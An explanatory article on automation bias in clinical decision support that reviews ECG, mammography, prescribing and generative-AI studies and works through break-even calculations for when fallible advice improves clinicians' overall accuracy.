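# Automation bias in clinical decision support, and why training programmes restrict generative AI for diagnosis and treatment planning

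## What automation bias is and how it arises in clinical work

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice without adequate checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Psychologists studying aircraft cockpits described it in the 1990s. It matters in medicine because hospitals use software that warns of drug interactions, interprets electrocardiograms and marks suspicious spots on scans. It matters more now that doctors can use generative AI, which produces new text or images from a prompt, to get a diagnosis and treatment plan for almost any case.

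Southern and Arnsten (2009) showed the problem in a small trial, *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*. They gave 105 residents (qualified doctors in supervised specialty training) a short case of a patient with chest pain and an electrocardiogram (ECG), a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Each resident took a handout from a concealed stack. Some handouts had only the tracing, and others added an incorrect computer interpretation. According to *Article review* (2010), on the blog Little White Coats, it read "ACUTE MI", meaning a heart attack, between rows of asterisks. The patient actually had pericarditis, an inflammation of the sac around the heart, and the tracing was not diagnostic. Ten percent of the residents who saw only the tracing recommended urgent revascularization, a procedure to restore blood flow through the coronary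 arteries, compared with 30% of those who also saw the false interpretation.

A typical resident misled by the printout judged the tracing much as colleagues without the printout did, but then proposed an invasive procedure for a woman with pericarditis. Southern and Arnsten found no significant difference between the groups in how they read the ECG, only in what they proposed to do about it. Even among the 48 residents who thought the tracing showed a heart problem, 54% of those with the printout wanted revascularization, against 25% of those without. A supervisor who asked only what the ECG showed would have missed the effect. The trial used a single ECG on paper, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other cases.

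An ECG machine interprets only one tracing, while a generative model can be used for advice on a patient's whole case. Residency programmes have to decide whether trainees may use it this way, and some now restrict it. Whether they are right depends on how often the advice is wrong and how often a trainee would notice the error.

### Four kinds of clinical decision support

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific alerts, risk scores, image markings, diagnoses or treatment suggestions. *The Basics*, a US government primer, uses a wider definition that also includes documentation templates and standard sets of orders. Automation bias is mainly a worry with tools that give the clinician a judgement about a particular patient to accept or reject.

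Rule-based alerts are the oldest and simplest of these tools. A programmer writes a condition, such as "the patient's record lists a penicillin allergy and the doctor has ordered a penicillin", and a warning appears whenever it is met. Warnings about allergies, drug interactions and doses are among the most common, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *Clinical decision support (CDS) alerts*.

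A risk score combines many measurements into one number, such as the chance that a patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. This number can look more exact than it is. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, cites a sepsis model already used in hospitals that had an area under the curve of 0.63 when outside researchers tested it. On this measure, 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means the model perfectly separates patients who have the condition from those who do not.

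Image-reading tools mark possible cancers on a mammogram or outline a polyp on the screen during a colonoscopy, and ECG software interprets a heart tracing. In each case, the doctor sees the raw evidence and the machine's reading of it together.

Generative models are the newest kind of decision support and the least confined to one task. A resident can describe a case in ordinary language to GPT-4 or one of its successors and get back a ranked list of diagnoses, an argument for each, and a plan.

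Large language models, the generative models that matter most here, build an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train a model to predict the next token in a vast body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers to correct its errors. Further training favours the kinds of answer that people or automatic graders rate highly. When a resident types in a case, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. This process does not include checking the answer against the patient's chart. Moëll and Sand Aronsson (2025), in *Harm Reduction Strategies for Thoughtful Use of Large Language Models*, warn that models can therefore fabricate plausible statements, citations and data. Newer models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and many can look up documents,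 which helps. But models produce false sentences by the same process as true ones, so the false ones are just as well written.

Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis first?*, describes a written case from a trial in Lahore, Pakistan. A 55-year-old woman had drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing, weakness that worsened through the day, and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disorder of the signal between nerve and muscle. The AI diagnosed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a fatal degeneration of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electromyogram, a recording of electrical activity in muscle, that nobody had given the physicians. The researchers had planted this error to see whether physicians would catch it, so it does not show how often models make errors on their own. Sánchez thinks it is plausible but untested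 that fluent prose makes automation bias worse.

### From the cockpit to the clinic

The term comes from the work of the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka. They and their colleagues defined it in *Automation Bias* as using automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people use the cue as a shortcut instead of carefully finding and assessing the information themselves.

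Automation bias leads doctors to make two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, as the residents did when they acted on the false heart-attack printout. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not flag it. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports an experiment in which participants acted on false alerts and overlooked dangerous prescriptions when the software gave no alert.

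*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that isolates the two errors unusually well. Eighty undergraduates flew a simple simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and press the right button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marker. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to do. Skitka warned this half that the aid could be wrong, and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

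The aid gave no prompt for six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. For another six events, the aid gave an instruction that conflicted with the instrument readings. Students followed it 3.92 times on average, and nearly a quarter followed it all six times. Yet students with the aid got more events right over the whole session, about 89 against 84, because the aid was correct most of the time. This matters for any decision to ban a tool, because the aid raised overall accuracy while causing errors that were rare without it.

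In a second experiment, Skitka tried to prevent the errors. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling people that they must verify every instruction or displaying the word "Verify" beside each one. Teaching students about the two errors beforehand reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six, but did not reduce omission errors.

These students had only a few minutes' practice, but professionals make such errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes a simulator trial in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although five other indicators gave them reason not to. Mosier and colleagues also found that pilots in airline-type cockpits, when explaining their decisions, tended to "remember" confirming cues that had never appeared. A doctor's later account of why a diagnosis seemed right may be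 no more reliable.

In *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) reviewed research from several fields, with a focus on healthcare. They started from the observation, close to Skitka's result, that most studies find decision support improves performance overall and that people often fail to recognise the new errors it introduces. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, extends the worry to treatment plans. It predicts errors such as starting HIV drugs too early in a patient who also has a cryptococcal infection, a fungal disease in which the timing of HIV treatment matters a great deal.

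### Why people accept wrong advice

The explanation closest to the original definition of automation bias is that relying on an aid saves effort. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, link this to the "cognitive miser" hypothesis that people spend as little mental effort as a task allows. The simulator results only partly fit this explanation. Students with the aid watched the gauges less, but they rated the task just as difficult and effortful as students without it did, and any effort they saved did not improve their tracking of the target.

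A second explanation is the time and thought needed to check a recommendation independently. According to Romeo and Conti, people defer more when checking is harder, and *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of generative AI in medical education, makes the same point. A doctor can check an allergy alert in seconds by opening the allergy list, but checking a page of diagnostic argument means going back to the chart for every finding it mentions and looking for any it left out. Effort can't fully explain the bias, though, because Skitka's students had the correct gauges on the same screen as the false instruction and still followed the instruction most of the time.

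Automation bias also arises from the trust that builds up over a run of correct advice. A clinician who checks a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will find the check unnecessary 95 times, and it is hard to keep checking with full attention. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that clinicians may become less vigilant because a model rarely errs, and so miss the few errors it makes. So although improving a tool reduces the number of wrong recommendations, it may also reduce the share of them that anyone catches.

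Researchers often call this decline in monitoring automation complacency. Some treat it as separate from automation bias, while Romeo and Conti use the two terms interchangeably. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, found that complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they do on most hospital shifts. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* identifies the end of a shift as another time of risk. Time pressure also increases the risk. According to *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, the US Food and Drug Administration singles out urgent situations in its guidance on decision-support software and still regulates software for time-critical decisions as a medical device. Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe a hypothetical case in which a junior doctor in a busy emergency department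 types in a description of a patient's unusual chest pain, reads that muscle strain or anxiety is most likely, and delays the blood test that would have revealed a heart attack.

The last proposed cause is a sense that the machine shares the responsibility. PSQH's *Understanding of Human Over-Reliance on Technology* describes people mentally handing over a task, and the duty that goes with it, to the system. In Skitka's first experiment, the students who agreed most strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. This is only a correlation, and the students filled in the questionnaire afterwards, so their errors could have shaped their answers. Mosier and colleagues found that making pilots accountable as part of the experiment had no significant effect, but pilots who said they felt accountable anyway double-checked more and made fewer errors. If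 the same holds for doctors, a rule that the resident remains responsible for every decision may change little unless the resident already feels responsible.

### Reasonable trust, and bias in the data

Relying on a tool is not in itself a bias. Few doctors repeat a laboratory's sodium measurement before acting on it, and this is accepted practice. Deferring to an AI diagnosis can also be sensible. In a comparison reported by Medical Economics in August 2026, OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases. Twenty internal medicine physicians, working on 302 of those cases, did so 15.9% of the time. On cases like these, a resident who always deferred to the model would be right far more often than one who never did. epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), a synopsis of a *JAMA* article, raises the possibility that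 physician supervision sometimes lowers accuracy, because clinicians can be poor judges of when to trust a model.

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. People can miss this goal by relying on advice too much or too little. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, describes a trial in which emergency dispatchers in Copenhagen received alerts from software that recognised cardiac arrests in phone calls faster than they did and missed fewer. The dispatchers did not identify significantly more arrests with the alerts than without them, apparently because they tended to disregard the alerts.

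Agreement with a tool does not show whether a doctor has relied on it well, because the doctor may have looked again or may just have felt reassured. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* came close to distinguishing these cases by asking radiology residents reading mammograms why they had revised an assessment after seeing the AI's output. When they changed the category they had assigned to the image, they gave various reasons, including that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked. When they changed only their confidence in the assessment, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves. The second pattern is worrying because their confidence changed without any new look at the breast tissue.

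Automation bias is also different from bias in a model's training data, because it is a fault in how a person uses the model and would remain even if the data were perfectly fair. As an example of data bias, Moëll and Sand Aronsson describe a model trained on old medical records that calls a patient from a minority group "uncooperative" where it would describe another patient as "expressing concerns". The two biases compound each other, because a skewed description does more harm when the doctor copies it into the notes unread.

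### Students, residents and supervising physicians

How well a person can check a tool depends partly on how far they are in their training. A medical student, who is not yet a doctor, examines patients and proposes plans that someone qualified must approve. A resident has graduated and treats patients and writes orders under supervision for several years while learning a specialty. Some then become fellows, who train further in a narrower field such as cardiology. The supervising physician, whom American hospitals call the attending, has finished training and is responsible for the patient's care. "Trainee" covers both students and residents.

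Accuracy in reading ECGs rises with training. EMOttawa's *Computer Based ECG Interpretation* (2021) summarises a review of 78 studies with more than 10,000 participants. Without the computer's help, students read ECGs correctly 42% of the time, residents 56%, practising physicians 69%, and cardiologists and cardiology fellows 75%. A resident told to check the machine's interpretation against their own is therefore relying on a reading that is wrong 44% of the time. The attending who reviews the resident's work is more accurate, but still misreads almost a third of ECGs.

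## How to measure over-reliance, with a worked example

Residents' accuracy when working alone is not enough to predict how often they will catch a wrong recommendation. To measure that, researchers usually give clinicians a set of cases with advice attached and deliberately make the advice wrong in a known share of them. Each of these mistakes, called a seeded error, tests whether the clinician catches it. The false heart-attack printout and the Lahore trial's wrong diagnosis were both seeded errors.

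### The mammography experiment

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms and gave each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for findings in breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next but is not a diagnosis, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America.

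The study simulated an AI system that suggested a category for each mammogram, and the radiologists believed it was a real, new system. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10 mammograms, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it. It then suggested the wrong category for 12 of the next 40.

| Readers | Number | Average experience with mammograms | Accuracy with right suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
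|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

On average, an inexperienced reader got two or three of the 12 wrongly labelled mammograms right, and a very experienced reader got five or six. When the suggestions were right, the three groups did about equally well. A supervisor who reviewed only the cases with correct suggestions would think that a reader with five months' practice was as good as one with eleven years'.

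Inexperienced readers were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, an error that can send a healthy woman for more tests. Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment* reports that these readers gave the system's accuracy a median rating of nine out of ten and their own readings a two. They still gave the wrong category for about a fifth of the mammograms where the system's suggestion was right, so they were not simply copying it.

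### What each comparison can show

Comparing people's answers after right and wrong advice, as Dratsch and colleagues did, shows how strongly the answers depend on the advice, but not whether people would do better without it. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 78% alone, the right suggestions barely helped them and the wrong ones did a lot of harm. If they would have scored only 30% alone, most of the effect came from the right suggestions improving their scores, and the wrong ones did little harm. The results fit both possibilities, and Dratsch and colleagues acknowledged that they had not tested the radiologists without AI.

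The same gap affects experiments in which clinicians only accept or reject a recommendation. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 short written cases each, 10 with a correct AI recommendation and 11 with a wrong one. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected about 16% of the correct ones. But a nurse who accepted a wrong diagnosis might have reached it alone, in which case the AI did not mislead her.

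Choudhury and colleagues also asked participants how much they trusted each recommendation. Participants trusted the wrong ones less on average but still accepted half of them. Asking people about trust is therefore a poor substitute for observing what they do. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reach the same conclusion in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, their review of how researchers measure reliance.

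To find out whether a tool helps overall, researchers need to compare how people perform with and without its advice. Southern and Arnsten did this by giving some residents the ECG without the printout. Researchers can also test the same people both ways, as Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) did with 10 breast-screening readers in *Automation bias in action*. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 39%, down from 71% when they worked alone. When the AI flagged a healthy breast, they correctly cleared 39% of cases, up from 21% when they worked alone, so they did better with the AI even though its advice was wrong.

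*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) distinguishes errors that doctors adopt from an AI from errors they would have made anyway. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. The AI produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors could see them in only 140. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its error 57% of the time if they could see its answer and 40% of the time if they could not. Most of the agreement with wrong advice was therefore not caused by the advice. The difference of about 17 points may be automation bias, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

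Overall, the doctors did better with the AI, including the correct diagnosis among their three answers in 75% of consultations, compared with 65% without it. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the tool, so these results call for some caution.

The other common method is to have clinicians commit to an answer, show them the advice and see whether they change their answer. Raees and Papangelis found this procedure in 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed. It is most informative when the first answer and the advice differ because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can infer reliance when the person already agreed with the machine.

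*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for two measures based on these disagreements. When the person was wrong at first and the AI was right, relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switched to the right answer. When the person was right at first and the AI was wrong, relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which the person kept the right answer.

Suppose a resident disagrees with an AI in 30 of 100 cases. In 20 of them the AI is right, and the resident switches to its answer in 15, so relative AI reliance is 75%. In the other 10 the resident is right but keeps their answer in only four, so relative self-reliance is 40%. The resident has gained 15 correct answers and lost six. The switch fraction, a cruder measure, is 70%, because the resident switched in 21 of the 30 disagreements. It does not distinguish the good changes from the bad.

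*Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Küper et al., 2025) reports a similar mix of gains and losses in an experiment with dermatologists. Their accuracy rose by 3% after correct advice and fell by 7% after incorrect advice, with a small gain overall.

The weakness of the before-and-after method is that committing to an answer first may change how people treat the advice. *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (2026), a study of people comparing photographs of faces, found that delaying the advice could make them follow wrong advice less but reject or miss correct advice more, with no change in overall performance. The order made little difference in an experiment described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, where six radiologists followed wrong advice in 36% of cases when they saw it first and 34%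 when they saw it second. If order does matter, a before-and-after experiment will poorly predict how a resident treats advice from a chatbot opened before thinking about the case.

### The break-even point

Whether a tool that causes automation bias still raises accuracy overall, as Skitka's simulator aid did, depends on how often its advice is right. If *p* is the share of cases with right advice, accuracy with the tool is

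*p* × (accuracy with right advice) + (1 − *p*) × (accuracy with wrong advice).

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, split the chance of missing a cancer in the same way. The expression can also be written as accuracy with wrong advice plus *p* times the gap between the two accuracies. Setting it equal to unaided accuracy and solving for *p* gives the break-even point. The tool helps when

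*p* > (unaided accuracy − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ (accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice).

This example assumes that the inexperienced radiologists would have been right 65% of the time without help, an illustrative figure that nobody measured. The break-even point is then (65 − 19.8) ÷ (79.7 − 19.8), or about 75%. The advice was right for 28 of the 40 test mammograms, or 70%. Accuracy with the tool was therefore 0.70 × 79.7 + 0.30 × 19.8, or about 62%, three points lower than the assumed accuracy without it.

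If the same readers had a tool that was right 90% of the time and responded to its advice in the same way, their accuracy would be about 74%, nine percentage points higher than on their own. They would still misread four out of five of the mammograms the tool labelled wrongly, but there would be few of these.

The answer is very sensitive to the assumed 65%. If the inexperienced readers would have scored 60% alone, the break-even point falls to about 67%, and the advice in the experiment would have helped them. If they would have scored 70%, it rises to about 84%. Each one-point increase in unaided accuracy raises the break-even point by about 1.7 points, so a programme that guesses its residents' unaided accuracy could easily reach the wrong decision.

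More experienced readers resist wrong advice more often, so they lose less from it, but they may still need a more accurate tool because they have less to gain from correct advice. If the very experienced radiologists would have scored 75% alone, which is again an assumption, the tool would have to be right about 80% of the time for them to break even.

The formula gives all mistakes equal weight, so a tool that prevented ten unnecessary blood tests and caused one missed heart attack would raise accuracy but could still do more harm than good.

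### When the tool fails on hard cases

The break-even formula also uses a single figure for unaided accuracy, which assumes that people working alone would do equally well on the cases the tool gets right and the cases it gets wrong. That may be roughly true of seeded errors, because researchers can choose which cases to put them in. But a real tool may make most of its errors on cases that are also hard for people.

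Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have scored 74% alone on the mammograms with right suggestions and 44% on those with wrong ones. Their accuracy across the 40 mammograms is still 65% unaided and 62% with the tool. But right advice now raises accuracy by only about six points instead of 15, and wrong advice lowers it by about 24 points instead of 45. The tool helps when *p* times the gain is greater than (1 − *p*) times the loss, so the break-even value of *p* rises from 75% to about 81%. Wrong advice does less damage because the readers would have got many of those cases wrong anyway. Right advice also helps less, because it mostly confirms what they would have seen for themselves.

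Strigini and colleagues describe this overlap with a covariance, which is positive when the tool and the reader tend to fail on the same cases and negative when they tend to fail on different ones. A positive covariance means that the tool adds less than its own accuracy suggests. They point out that software especially good at finding the cancers people miss could be very useful even if it were much worse on most other cancers. A model's score on a set of test cases is therefore not enough to tell how much it would help a resident, because that depends on whether the model is right when the resident is wrong.

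The counts published by Cusacovich and colleagues let us calculate how much the overlap mattered in their study. When the AI's suggestions were hidden, the doctors' first diagnosis was right in about 64% of consultations where the AI was right, but in only about 30% where it was wrong. The AI was indeed failing on the harder cases. When the doctors could see its suggestions, the figures were about 82% and 12%.

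About half of the 70-point gap between those last two numbers was there without the AI, so automation bias can't explain all of it. Right suggestions raised accuracy by about 18 points and wrong ones lowered it by about the same amount, so the tool would help if it was right more than half the time. It was right in 64% of the consultations where doctors could see it. First diagnoses improved from 51% correct to 56%, although a difference this size could be due to chance.

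### Why results may differ in practice

Sánchez accepts the mammography experiment as evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not as an estimate of how much harm such advice does in routine screening. One reason is that the advice was wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than it would be from a system in clinical use. Putting a realistic error rate into the break-even formula does not fully correct for this, because radiologists may check less when a tool is rarely wrong, and their accuracy with wrong advice could then be even lower than 19.8%. If the tool is often wrong, they may instead become suspicious and reject good advice.

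Feedback could have a similar effect. Choudhury and colleagues told participants after every case whether the recommendation had been correct, and awarded or deducted points. Doctors on a ward may not learn for days, or ever, that a diagnosis was wrong.

Researchers also choose which cases to include and how obvious the errors are. According to Strigini and colleagues, fewer than 1% of women screened for breast cancer have it, but trials include a much higher proportion of cancers so that they can finish in a reasonable time. Readers may look harder, or call more images suspicious, when they expect more cancers. In the experiment AuntMinnieEurope describes, half the mammograms showed cancer, and the researchers created errors by moving the AI's recommendation up or down one category, so that it stayed plausible. A blatant error would probably have fooled fewer people. The mistakes a language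 model makes on its own could be easier or harder to spot than the ones researchers invent.

Most experiments outside radiology use vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. The writer of a vignette has already chosen the facts that matter, whereas a doctor with a real patient has to find them, and wrong advice could stop the search too early. On the other hand, a real patient can come back, and a later test can expose the mistake before it does harm, while a vignette usually ends once the doctor has answered.

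Nobody is hurt when a participant gets a vignette wrong. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when getting the right answer matters more to them, which suggests experiments could exaggerate the problem. But participants often work without the interruptions and competing tasks of a hospital shift, which could make them more careful than they would be at work. Raees and Papangelis also found that 20 of the 22 experiments they reviewed used novices, many of them recruited online, so most of this research is only indirect evidence about doctors.

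Even an experiment with an unaided group may not show whether a ban would make residents more or less accurate. Residents who may not use a chatbot can still open a clinical practice guideline or phone a senior colleague, but Cusacovich and colleagues told their doctors not to look anything up, with or without the AI. To measure the effect of a ban, researchers would have to compare the AI with those alternatives.

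## Evidence from alerts, prescribing systems and image-reading tools

Most of what researchers know about the effects of wrong advice in medicine comes from tools older than generative AI. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt's systematic review covered 74 papers and found "a fairly robust and generic effect", as quoted in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*. Goddard (2012) discusses the same research at greater length and more cautiously in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*. Few of the researchers set out to study how wrong advice changes decisions. Most reported the effect in passing, and they rarely stated how often the tool was right.

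Only four of the healthcare experiments were similar enough to combine. In each, some people worked with faulty computer output and others without it. Those with the faulty output made the error in question in 231 of 427 decisions (54%), compared with 172 of 407 (42%) for those without it. After weighting the four studies, Goddard estimated that wrong advice multiplied the risk of a wrong decision by 1.26. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 1.11 to 1.44.

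The 42% error rate among people who never saw the wrong advice matters as much as the risk ratio of 1.26. Wrong advice added about 12 errors per 100 decisions, so most of the errors made with it would probably have happened anyway. Similarly, the Spanish family doctors often reached the AI's wrong diagnosis by themselves.

The estimate is also less exact than the interval suggests. Three of the four experiments used ECGs. The fourth tested whether nurses caught more errors in handwritten orders for children's drug infusions than in computer-generated ones, which does not really test diagnostic advice. *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making* included 105 residents, but the analysis counts 210 decisions from that trial, apparently one for each resident's reading and one for their choice of treatment. Two answers from the same person are not independent,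 so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

Goddard thought the clearest sign of automation bias was a clinician changing a right answer to a wrong one after consulting the tool. In four studies this happened in 6% to 11% of cases. The tools still did more good than harm where Goddard gives figures for both. In one study, clinicians reached the correct diagnosis after consultation in 12% of cases and lost it in 6%. In another, the share of correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, even though clinicians abandoned a right answer in 7% of cases. The highest rate, 11%, came from an experiment in which doctors chose their own electronic references, so looking something up can also lead a doctor to abandon a right answer. None of these studies had a control group, so nobody knows how many of the doctors would have changed their minds just by thinking for longer.

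### Computer-read electrocardiograms

*Computer decision support as a source of interpretation error* (Tsai and colleagues, 2003) is the most informative ECG experiment on the effects of both correct and incorrect advice. Thirty internal medicine residents interpreted some ECGs with the computer's reading attached and others without it. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 68% when the reading was correct and fell from 57% to 48% when it was incorrect, a drop that could have been due to chance. But the residents agreed with the computer's mistakes about twice as often when they could see them (68% against 35%), and chance does not explain that difference.

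Correct readings therefore raised residents' accuracy by about 15 points, and incorrect ones lowered it by about eight. By the break-even formula, the computer would have improved these residents' overall accuracy if it was right more than about 36% of the time, a low threshold. The effect of the false heart-attack printout looks worse because every printout shown to residents in that trial was wrong.

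*Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* examined 988 patients in Swedish primary care whose ECG software had diagnosed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, two disturbances of heart rhythm. Doctors often treat these conditions with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. The software was usually right, but it was wrong for 89 patients. Doctors left 36 of those errors uncorrected, and 12 patients received anticoagulants they should not have had.

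When the software was wrong, doctors failed to correct it about 40% of the time, but only about one in 80 of all the patients it flagged received the wrong treatment. Some of the 36 doctors might have misread the tracing even without the software. The study also relied on patient records, which may not mention every correction a doctor made. Still, the doctors were treating real patients and had as much reason to check as usual.

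### Electronic prescribing

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell et al., 2017) tested both kinds of error in one experiment and compared each with unaided performance. The participants were 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each worked through nine scenarios in a simulated prescribing system. In each scenario, they read a patient's history and entered a list of medicines, one of which was dangerous for that patient. A pharmacist judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal and five others serious.

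In three scenarios, the students had no alerts. In another three, the system alerted them only to the dangerous medicine. In the remaining three, it gave no alert for the dangerous medicine and a false alert for a safe one.

| Outcome | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenarios in which the student prescribed the dangerous medicine | 49% | 8% | 78% |
| Scenarios in which the student withheld a safe medicine | 7% | 5% | 64% |
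| Prescribing errors of all kinds | 320 | 132 | 597 |

The researchers told the students that the alerts had occasionally been incorrect. They also told them to always double-check, and to trust the drug reference if it disagreed with an alert. The students could open the reference from the alert itself or from the ordering screen. Almost two-thirds of the time, they still withheld a medicine the patient needed because of a false alert.

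Even so, alerts like these could be worth having. Correct alerts prevented 188 errors and wrong ones added 277, so the system would reduce errors overall if it behaved correctly in more than about 60% of scenarios. This estimate assumes that students would respond the same way at any level of accuracy, and it treats a withheld medicine and a potentially lethal prescription as equally serious. The system was also designed to fail in both directions for the same patient. A real system would seldom do that, so a typical failure should do less harm.

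The participants were students, and only seven of the 120 had any training in electronic prescribing. Without alerts, they missed half the dangerous prescriptions, so the software had a lot of room to help. An experienced prescriber who already catches most errors would gain less from correct alerts. The experiment can't show how much less harm wrong alerts would do to such a prescriber's accuracy.

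### Computer-aided mammography

Before current AI systems, breast-screening clinics tried computer-aided detection (CAD), which marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for the reader to examine. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how readers respond when CAD misses a cancer. They assembled 60 cases, including 30 cancers, and deliberately chose 20 cancers on which CAD had failed. Twenty British film readers, who had all used the tool in an earlier trial, decided which women to recall for further tests.

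The readers did so badly that Alberdi and colleagues suspected the cases were just very hard. They therefore ran a second study in which 19 other readers judged the same cases without CAD.

| Type of cancer | Number of cancers | Recalled by readers with CAD | Recalled by readers without CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD marked the cancer | 10 | 81% | 90% |
| CAD marked only other areas | 11 | 53% | 66% |
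| CAD marked nothing | 9 | 21% | 46% |
| All cancers | 30 | 52% | 68% |

Both suspicions were partly right. Six experienced readers later reviewed the cancers, knowing where each one was, and their judgements suggested that six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the films. With those six cancers excluded, the percentages for unmarked cancers still differed, at 33% against 54%.

One weakness of the comparison is that readers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, because the second study was an afterthought. Radiologists made up 12 of the 20 readers with CAD but only six of the 19 without. The CAD group also recalled fewer of the cancers that CAD had marked correctly, where the tool should have helped them, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. But reluctance alone does not easily explain why the gap was nine points on marked cancers and 25 on unmarked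 ones.

These readers were not necessarily careless. The tool put about two marks on the average case, most of them on harmless features, so a film with no marks was unusual and, in the readers' experience, probably normal. Alberdi and colleagues thought that some readers searched unmarked films less thoroughly. Others may have noticed something ambiguous and dismissed it because the computer had not marked it. The readers had instructions to look at the films before the marks, but this would have done little to prevent the second kind of mistake.

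Some readers also did not notice that the tool was failing. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire afterwards, four thought CAD had missed the same proportion of cancers as in the earlier trial, when it had missed more than twice that proportion. Five thought its marks had been more useful this time because there were fewer distracting ones. Clinicians' impressions of a tool may therefore be an unreliable way to detect that it has stopped working.

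In the earlier trial, 50 readers each judged 180 cases with and without CAD, and on average were about equally accurate both ways. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether that average hid effects in opposite directions. With CAD, the 44 weaker readers' detection rate for the 45 easier cancers rose by 1.6 percentage points, while the six best readers' rate for the 15 hard cancers fell by 14.5 points, from about 40%.

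CAD correctly marked only four of those 15 hard cancers, compared with 37 of the 45 easier ones, so it gave the best readers little help where they needed it. Strigini and colleagues had warned about this overlap between human and machine failures.

The analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues is good evidence that an average effect of zero can hide real effects, but weaker evidence that CAD harms the best readers in particular. The researchers picked out the six best readers from their scores without CAD. Some of the six had probably been lucky, and would have scored lower on a second reading whether or not they used a tool. The researchers considered this explanation and thought it unlikely. But they also chose the dividing lines between good and weaker readers, and between easy and hard cancers, after looking at the results, and they called the analysis exploratory.

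### Newer models, human advice and explanations

Better software has not eliminated automation bias. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong suggestions that they believed came from a modern AI system. In an eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues, breast-screening readers using AI caught far fewer of the cancers it missed than they did when reading alone.

People may defer to any confident adviser, human or automated. Gaube and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Do as AI say*. They showed 265 physicians chest X-rays along with diagnostic advice that was sometimes wrong. About half the physicians were radiologists, and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought it came from an AI, but the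 other physicians did not. Wrong advice lowered diagnostic accuracy whether it was attributed to an AI or a human.

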